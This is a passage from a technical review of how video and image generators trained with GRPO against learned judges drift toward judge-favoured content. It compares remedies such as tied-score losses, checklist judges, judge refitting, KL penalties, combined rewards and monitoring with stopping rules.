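which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. When one passing video has people and the other doesn't, this pushes their scores together, so it acts directly on a content preference. A developer could apply the same loss to matched pairs, labelling a market with shoppers and the same market without them as a tie, and keep other pairs aside to check the result. Nobody seems to have tested this on a video judge. Lian and colleagues didn't look for content preferences, and they warn that ties make sense only where two passing videos have practically the same quality. That may be true of deformity, but a pass for beauty would hide a wide range.

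They trained HunyuanVideo by GRPO against several judges and measured human fidelity, a VBench-2.0 score that averages anatomy, clothing and identity:

| Judge used in training | Human fidelity |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.843 |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 0.870 |
| New judge, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 0.869 |
| New judge, with ties among passing videos | 0.900 |

The last two judges had almost the same accuracy on labelled pairs, 77.6% and 78.3%, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge will work in training. The new architecture, which uses several layers of the VLM instead of only the last, contributed less than the ties. Replacing it with a simpler one that uses the probability of the word "yes" lowered human fidelity from 0.900 to 0.886.

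Some of these gains may not reflect better videos. Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from identity, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while anatomy hardly changed. Reduced movement could explain part of the rise in identity, but the paper reports no dynamic degree for these runs. VideoReward's motion-quality score also rose, but it too favours still clips.

Lian and colleagues think ties help because they stop GRPO from giving very large advantages to a few top videos. This works when a group contains both passing and failing videos. If every video in a group passes, the scores are nearly equal, and GRPO magnifies any remaining content preference when it divides by the spread of the scores. A judge with tied scores therefore works better with a version of GRPO that skips this division.

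#### Checklists

A judge that gives one overall score can raise it for any reason, but a checklist limits the reasons. *FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a checklist for each video and verifies every item against the frames before calculating the score. For prompt fit, a language model splits the prompt into yes/no requirements and gives each a weight. The score is $\sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if requirement $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Extra shoppers satisfy no requirement for "a street market at dawn", so they can't raise this score unless they affect the verification of another item.

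Content can affect the coherence score more easily. A VLM first lists the things and actions in the video without seeing the prompt, and another model checks each for deformities or impossible motion. The score is a weighted average of how clean each item is, so a busy scene doesn't lose points merely for containing more items. But an average can also reward unrequested content. Suppose the only item is an action with importance 5 that fails half its checks, for a score of 0.50. If weights equal importance, adding two flawless bystanders with importance 3 each raises the score to 0.77 without improving the action.

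Running several large models for every video is too slow for training, so Zhang and colleagues used the checklists to produce about 88,000 scored explanations and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on them. On their benchmark of 250 videos, its average error against human ratings on a five-point scale was 0.78, compared with 1.33 for the same VLM before training and 0.73 for the full checklist procedure. But the small judge doesn't build or verify a checklist when it scores a video. It has learned only to imitate the results, so it could still raise a score for something that was never on a checklist.

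The evidence on generated videos comes from best-of-8 selection, in which a judge picks one of eight videos generated for each prompt. For the smallest Wan2.1 model, selecting with the new judge gave a VBench total score of 82.36, compared with 80.40 for random selection. The new judge also beat the other judges tested on all three generators. The total doesn't describe a single set of selected videos, because the selection used whichever of the three scores best suited each VBench dimension. Zhang and colleagues haven't used the judge to train a generator, and a good best-of-8 result is little evidence of how well the judge would work in training.

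#### Votes of several judges

A majority vote among several judges can correct one judge's mistake, but it doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share, and can even strengthen it. Suppose each of three judges chooses the version with people in 66% of matched pairs. If their choices are otherwise independent, the majority chooses that version in 73%.

Averaging the scores has a similar effect in GRPO. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a prompt, each judge's own random error has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the shared preference has a size of 0.2. For one judge, the preference is 0.63 times the spread of the scores. Averaging nine judges reduces the random error to 0.1 but leaves the preference at 0.2, which is now 1.41 times the spread. The averaged score measures quality more reliably, but each update also pushes harder towards the favoured content. Each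 added judge also increases the compute needed for scoring. A developer should therefore use results on matched pairs to choose judges whose preferences point in opposite directions.

### Refitting the judge during training

All these repairs fix the judge before training starts. CoRe, the method by Su and colleagues, keeps updating it as the generator changes. The judge is a small scoring head that reads features from the generator's own network. One iteration goes as follows:

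1. Take a prompt with two reference videos, a preferred one $x^+$ and a less preferred one $x^-$. Let the generator make its own video $\hat x$ for the same prompt, and bring all three to the same noise level.
2. Update the scoring head so that $x^+$ scores above both $\hat x$ and $x^-$.
3. Repeat this with fresh samples until the head has had ten updates.
4. Hold the head fixed and update the generator once, passing the gradient through its last denoising step.

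The head's three-way loss, with $\ell$ for its raw score, is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big)+\tfrac12\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. With the first term alone, the head would learn to tell generated videos from reference videos, perhaps by some trace that no viewer would notice, and the generator would learn to hide that trace. The second term also makes the head rank reference videos by quality, and it remains informative when generated videos become hard to recognise. This argument is sensible, but none of the ablations tests it by removing the second term.

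Refitting alone didn't prevent collapse. In the first version, the generator had to reach a fixed target score of 0.9. The head gave both generated and reference videos about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and every update pushed it toward a higher score. CoRe replaces this with a relative target. Its reward loss is $\max(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat x))$, which is zero once the generated video scores at least as high as the reference video for the same prompt. The loss was zero in 44% of updates. CoRe also uses two anchors. One keeps the generated video's features close to those of the reference video, and the other is the ordinary flow-matching loss.

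| Run | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Refitting with fixed target, step 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 |
| Same run, step 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 |
| Refitting with relative target | 69.4 | 65.9 |
| Relative target and feature anchor (CoRe) | 86.7 | 64.4 |

The relative target stops the loss of motion, and the feature anchor then adds motion, apparently because the generator copies the movement of the reference videos. The generator also copies their picture quality. Imaging quality stays below the starting model's, which Su and colleagues suggest is because the generator is moving towards the look of its 480p training videos. Subject consistency falls from 96.4 to 92.9.

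It is uncertain whether the videos are better overall, because the scores are mixed and people didn't rate the videos. CoRe raises VBench's total score from 83.96 to 84.92. In the main ablation, the average of six quality dimensions rises from 81.4 to 84.1, but the increase comes entirely from dynamic degree, and the average of the other five falls from 84.1 to 83.5. The appendix gives lower six-dimension averages for CoRe at the same step, 81.0 and 81.4 with two settings of the feature anchor, which are no higher than the starting model's.

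With a generator of 1.3 billion parameters, a full run of the method takes only about two hours on four H100 GPUs. Su and colleagues haven't tested a larger model.

Refitting could also limit drift in content. If people appear in 80% of the generated market videos but only 50% of the reference videos, their presence is a clue that a video is generated, and the first term of the loss trains the head to give videos with people lower scores. This would pull the generated share towards 50%, which may differ from the starting model's share. The second term counteracts this if the preferred reference videos show people more often than the less preferred ones. Su and colleagues call the reference videos real but take them from VideoDPO, so each update could pass the preferences of VideoDPO's composite score into the refitted judge.

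## Limiting how far the generator can drift

A developer who can't correct the judge, or doesn't trust the correction, can instead limit how far training follows the judge's scores. Developers usually do this with a KL penalty, which limits every kind of change in the generator. Other methods change how training combines or compares scores, and a developer could also control the content of the videos directly.

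### Choosing β

Once matched pairs have given a preference $b$, the exponential formula gives the smallest β that keeps an attribute's share under a chosen limit. Let $p_0$ be the share before training and $p_1$ the largest share the developer will accept. The odds may grow by a factor of at most

$$F = \frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}$$

so $e^{b/\beta}$ must stay below $F$, which means that β must exceed $b/\ln F$. To keep a 10% share below 20%, the odds may rise from 1/9 to 1/4. That makes $F = 2.25$, and β must exceed about $1.23\,b$. Other limits give:

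| Share before training | Largest accepted share | Smallest β |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.42 b |
| 10% | 15% | 2.16 b |
| 10% | 20% | 1.23 b |
| 10% | 30% | 0.74 b |
| 50% | 60% | 2.47 b |

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, $b$ has to be measured in those standard deviations. For a preference of 0.6 standard deviations with an interval of 0.4 to 0.8, β needs to be about 0.74, or 0.99 to cover the top of the interval. With several attributes, β needs to be the largest value that any of them requires. This β is higher than necessary if the run stops well before the optimum, and too low if videos with the attribute are also better made.

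A larger β also reduces the gain in quality. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured this trade-off on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their reward was the GenEval score, which checks things like the number, colour and position of objects. HPSv3 played no part in training, and diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ. The results after 2,000 steps include GARDO, their own method:

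| Run | GenEval (trained) | HPSv3 (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Same, with β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

A penalty with β = 0.01 prevented the fall in HPSv3, but the trained score reached only 0.81. A separate experiment on counting objects shows more clearly that the penalty slows real learning. Accuracy rose from 28% to 77% without a penalty, to 56% with β = 0.01 and to 41% with β = 0.04.

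Even so, a β of 0.01 is a weak penalty against a content preference. With a reward that runs from 0 to 1, content that starts at a 10% share stays below 20% at the optimum only if $b$ is under about 0.008. A β that protects image quality may therefore do little to prevent content drift.

One refinement applies the KL penalty mainly in the denoising steps where content takes shape. In their survey, Liu, He and Li describe DiverseGRPO, which uses a stronger penalty in the early steps and relaxes it later. They report 13% to 18% more diversity at matched quality. The early steps also set a video's large movements, so a stronger penalty there should slow improvements in motion and composition as well as drift.

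### Continued training on real video

A developer can also keep the generator close to real footage by adding the ordinary flow-matching loss to the training. DDRL, another method in the survey by Liu, He and Li, does this by reversing the usual divergence to $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$. This penalizes the generator for no longer making what the data contains, whereas the ordinary penalty discourages videos that the starting model seldom makes.

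The difference affects content. If the data has the attribute in a share $d$ of videos, quality is equal, and the reversed penalty has weight α, the best generator's share $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{b}{\alpha} = \frac{1-d}{1-p} - \frac{d}{p}$$

With $d = 10\%$ and $b = 0.2$, a weight of 0.1 lets the share of market videos with people rise to 59% under the reversed penalty, compared with 45% under the ordinary one. At a weight of 0.02, the reversed penalty still leaves 9% of market videos without people, while the ordinary one leaves almost none. Real footage is therefore better at keeping the less favoured content from disappearing than at preventing moderate drift. It also pulls the generator towards the share in the footage, so the developer has to choose that share deliberately.

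According to the survey, the evidence for DDRL comes from over a million GPU hours of experiments and 10,000 human evaluations. In Su and colleagues' smaller video run, the flow-matching anchor prevented visible collapse, but the videos still lost motion.

### Several rewards at once

A second reward can oppose the first one's preference. The Meituan LongCat Team (2025), in *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, describes training a 13.6-billion-parameter video generator with GRPO. When HPSv3 was the only reward, the generator drifted towards static videos. The final recipe combines three kinds of reward:

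- **Visual quality:** HPSv3 scores every frame against the fixed prompt "A high-quality image". It also scores frames against the video's caption, and only the best 30% of frames count, because a video's content changes over time.
- **Motion quality:** a judge based on VideoAlign, fine-tuned on the company's own labels, scores a greyscale copy of the video.
- **Text fit:** another fine-tuned VideoAlign judge scores the video in colour.

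Giving the motion judge greyscale input is a simple way to correct one content preference, since colour can't affect its score. The fixed prompt may have the opposite effect, because it removes prompt fit from the score, where it could have offset HPSv3's preference for polish.

The LongCat team says that the motion reward counteracts the tendency toward static video, and illustrates this with example videos, which are weak evidence of how large the effect is. The fine-tuning may also be essential, because VideoAlign's original motion score can favour still clips.

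LongCat-Video computes a separate advantage for each reward and takes their weighted sum, so preferences measured in spreads combine with the same weights. If the visual judge scores still clips 0.6 spreads higher than moving ones, and the motion judge scores moving clips 0.4 spreads higher, equal weights leave a net preference for still clips. A weight of 0.4 on the visual judge and 0.6 on the motion judge cancels it. Using matched pairs to choose weights this way is a proposal with no published test. Weights that cancel a preference about motion also won't generally cancel one about people.

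Combining rewards doesn't guarantee that all of them improve, since the generator can gain most from whichever is easiest to raise. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on an equally weighted sum of four judges. HPS scored the new image above the starting model's in 83% of cases, but the other three judges did so in only 47% to 52%. Giving two of those three four times the weight of HPS reduced the HPS figure only to 80%. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation in their images but didn't eliminate it.

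#### Weights that change during training

*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies two problems with using fixed weights for the components of a video reward. The generator can raise one component's score at the expense of another, for example by producing flicker or camera shake that earns a higher motion score. As training proceeds, a component's scores within a group may also become too similar to distinguish better videos from worse ones.

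The TaRoS method recalculates the weights for every group of videos. A component gets more weight when its average score is high compared with a threshold, and when its scores are more unequal than those of the next component in a fixed order. A softmax turns these two quantities into weights that add up to 1.

Training the smallest Wan2.1 model with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge raised its total VBench score from 79.58 to 79.72 with fixed weights and to 80.56 with TaRoS's changing weights. In a test with three reward components, fixed weights raised VideoAlign's motion and text scores but lowered its visual score from 3.448 to 3.412, while TaRoS raised all three. The two methods hardly differed on an aesthetic score not used in training (5.246 and 5.252). In a study with 65 raters that compared TaRoS with the untrained generator, 52% of votes favoured TaRoS on visual quality and 17% went against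 it. Because the study used that baseline, it supports the training as a whole more than the changing weights.

It is also unclear how much the weights change. If scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.75, and the formula uses the plain sigmoid that Li, Liang and colleagues give as an example, the average score can make one component's weight at most 1.27 times another's. The inequality term adds very little, at about 0.01 for 16 scores that average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either the actual function is much steeper, or something else produced most of the gain.

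TaRoS doesn't target content preferences. If a component's scores differ only because some videos show people, the formula counts that difference as useful information. Li, Liang and colleagues say that the method reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

### Changing the comparison

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which inflates tiny preferences. Removing this division takes no extra compute, but in the GARDO experiment it raised the held-out HPSv3 score only from 6.73 to 6.91. LongCat-Video instead divides by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch. In the earlier example of four videos tied on quality, if the preference were 0.02 and the largest standard deviation were 0.2, the video with people would get an advantage of 0.075 instead of 1.73.

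Pref-GRPO, by Wang, Li and colleagues, uses win rates from pairwise comparisons as rewards, which may reduce noise but doesn't remove a consistent preference in the judge. On their benchmark of how well images match their prompts, it scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on scores from the judge UnifiedReward. Only the UnifiedReward run drifted towards dark images. However, the pairwise judge was a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, so the improvement may come from the judge as much as from the win rates. Comparing every pair in a group of eight images also takes 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

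#### Penalising only suspicious samples

GARDO applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of images. It ranks the images in a batch by the training reward and by two other judges, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, then penalizes those that rank much higher by the training reward than by the other two. GARDO also periodically resets the reference model to the current generator, so the penalty doesn't limit total drift.

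In the GenEval experiment, GARDO matched the GenEval score of GRPO without a penalty and scored much higher on HPSv3. Its HPSv3 score was still lower than the starting model's, while GRPO with the ordinary penalty scored higher than the starting model. GARDO's scores on ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor are weaker evidence, because GARDO used those two models to choose which images to penalise.

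The method suits failures that other judges can detect. If those judges also favor images with people, such images escape the penalty. The diversity bonus doesn't help much either. It multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, but only if the advantage is positive, so an image of an empty market that the judge scores below average gets no bonus, even if it is rare. He, Ye and colleagues tested only images and left open whether the extra judges would be practical for video.

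#### A ceiling for each prompt

Ba and colleagues argue that using one target score for all prompts causes reward hacking, because for some prompts no good image can reach it. They instead estimate which scores are attainable for each prompt. The starting model makes 50 images, and the method keeps those that no other image matches or beats on every reward. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards the scores of this set. The target matters only because training pushes an image's scores less as they get closer to it. If the loss were just a constant minus the reward, changing the constant would not change the gradient.

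The image generator in this experiment was Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. All four judges scored the new image above the starting model's in 17.1% of cases, compared with 13.7% for the best alternative. Ten raters preferred the new images to the starting model's 76% of the time. Estimating the ceilings took two hours, or about 12% of the training time. A later stage drops the fixed ceilings and uses the two most accurate judges to set new targets as the generator improves.

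A ceiling on the judge's score keeps the generator near scores that the starting model has already reached. This helps against unfamiliar images but doesn't remove a content preference. If the judge favors images with people, people appear in 10% of images, and quality is equal, the highest-scoring of 50 images will show people 99.5% of the time. A developer could estimate separate ceilings for images with and without people, but this is only a proposal.

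### Controlling content directly

A constraint on content can limit drift without preventing other improvements. The following three methods are proposals, and apparently no one has published a test of them on video generators trained against a judge.

**Explicit prompts.** The developer adds "with shoppers" to some training prompts and "nobody about" to others, matching how often the starting model already shows people. If the generator follows these prompts, the videos in each group either all show people or all show none, so the judge's preference cancels when their scores are compared. But users will still write prompts that don't mention people, such as "a street market at dawn", and the generator's behaviour on those may change because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

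**Comparison within the same content.** A classifier labels each video, and GRPO subtracts from each reward the average for videos in the group with the same label. For example, if four videos of markets score 0.70 and 0.66 with people and 0.60 and 0.56 without, the differences are 0.02, −0.02, 0.02 and −0.02, so the update no longer favours people. A video contributes nothing if no other video in its group has the same label. When 10% of videos show people, only 5% of four-video groups contain at least two such videos, compared with 49% of 16-video groups, so the method needs larger groups.

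The developer subtracts $\lambda(p-p_0)^2$ from the objective, where $p$ is the current share of videos with the attribute and $p_0$ is the share before training. In practice, this means deducting $2\lambda(p-p_0)$ from the reward of each video with the attribute. If the judge's preference adds $b = 0.2$ to the reward and $\lambda = 1$, the deduction cancels the preference once the share has risen by 10 percentage points. Unlike a fixed deduction, it adjusts if the estimate of $b$ was wrong. The share should be a running average over several updates, because the 128 videos from one update estimate a share near 20% only to within about ±7 points, while ten updates narrow this to about ±2.

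All three depend on knowing which attributes to control. The last two also reward the generator for fooling the classifier, perhaps with figures too small or blurred for it to detect.

The closest published work is on images. Liu, He and Li describe DisCo, which penalises similar faces in pictures of several people. It raised the proportion of distinct faces from below 50% to 98.6%, so a direct penalty on content can work. DiverseGRPO gives a bonus to images in small clusters of similar content. If people and empty markets form two clusters, this bonus pushes towards an equal split, so if only 10% of outputs showed people, the bonus itself would raise that share.

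### Monitoring and stopping

The developer should make videos for the same prompts and starting noise at every checkpoint, and track three things:

- the share of each attribute for which matched pairs showed a preference, overall and for each prompt
- dynamic degree
- the judge's score and a second judge's score.

Shares are easier to extrapolate as odds. If the share of videos that show people rises from 10% to 15% in 100 updates, and each update keeps multiplying the odds by the same factor, the share will be 22% after 200 updates and 31% after 300.

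The stopping rule has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the limit is 20% and each checkpoint generates 500 videos. A rule that stops training when the measured share exceeds 17% will stop a generator whose true share is 20% about 95% of the time, and will almost never stop one whose true share is still 10%. The measurement is less precise if the 500 videos include several per prompt. After stopping, the developer returns to the last checkpoint under the limit, then either ends the run or continues with a stronger constraint.

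The developer should fix the limit, the sample size and the checkpoint intervals before training. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept 24% because the videos look good. The held-out judge for the final evaluation should play no part in deciding when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors of 0.05, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.09 better than it is.

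Ba and colleagues automated part of this for images. At regular intervals, GPT-4o compares new images with a description of early damage. If it detects damage, the system drops the judge that caused it and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with experts on 90.5% of 200 test images, and the checks added 0.4% to the resources used in training. This can catch distorted or oversaturated images, but a well-made market scene with two extra shoppers would pass, so the developer still has to count the shoppers.

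| Measure | Failure addressed | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Any large change | Slower real gains | Good for held-out scores on images; the rule for β is untested on video |
| Continued training on real video | Visible breakdown; loss of less favoured content | Suitable footage and extra compute | One video run avoided collapse but lost motion; large-scale support for DDRL only through a survey |
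| Several rewards | One judge's weaknesses | More scoring; weights to tune | Examples on video; one reward can still dominate |
| TaRoS | Trade-offs between rewards; tied scores | Scores for each component; thresholds to set | Small benchmark gains on video |
| No division, or the largest standard deviation | Inflated small differences | Almost none | Small effect on images without the division; the alternative used on video |
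| Pref-GRPO | Inflated noise in near-ties | 28 comparisons for eight images | Images only; the judge changed too |
| GARDO | Samples that other judges score lower | Two more judges | Images only; rewards based on objects and written text |
| Prompt-specific ceilings | Pushing scores beyond what a prompt allows | About 12% of training time | Images only, with human ratings |
| Explicit prompts, same-content comparison, share penalty | Drift in listed attributes | Extra prompts or a classifier; sometimes larger groups | Proposals |
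| Monitoring with a fixed stopping rule | Drift in listed attributes; visible damage | Several hundred videos per checkpoint | Damage detection tested on images; the share rule is a proposal |
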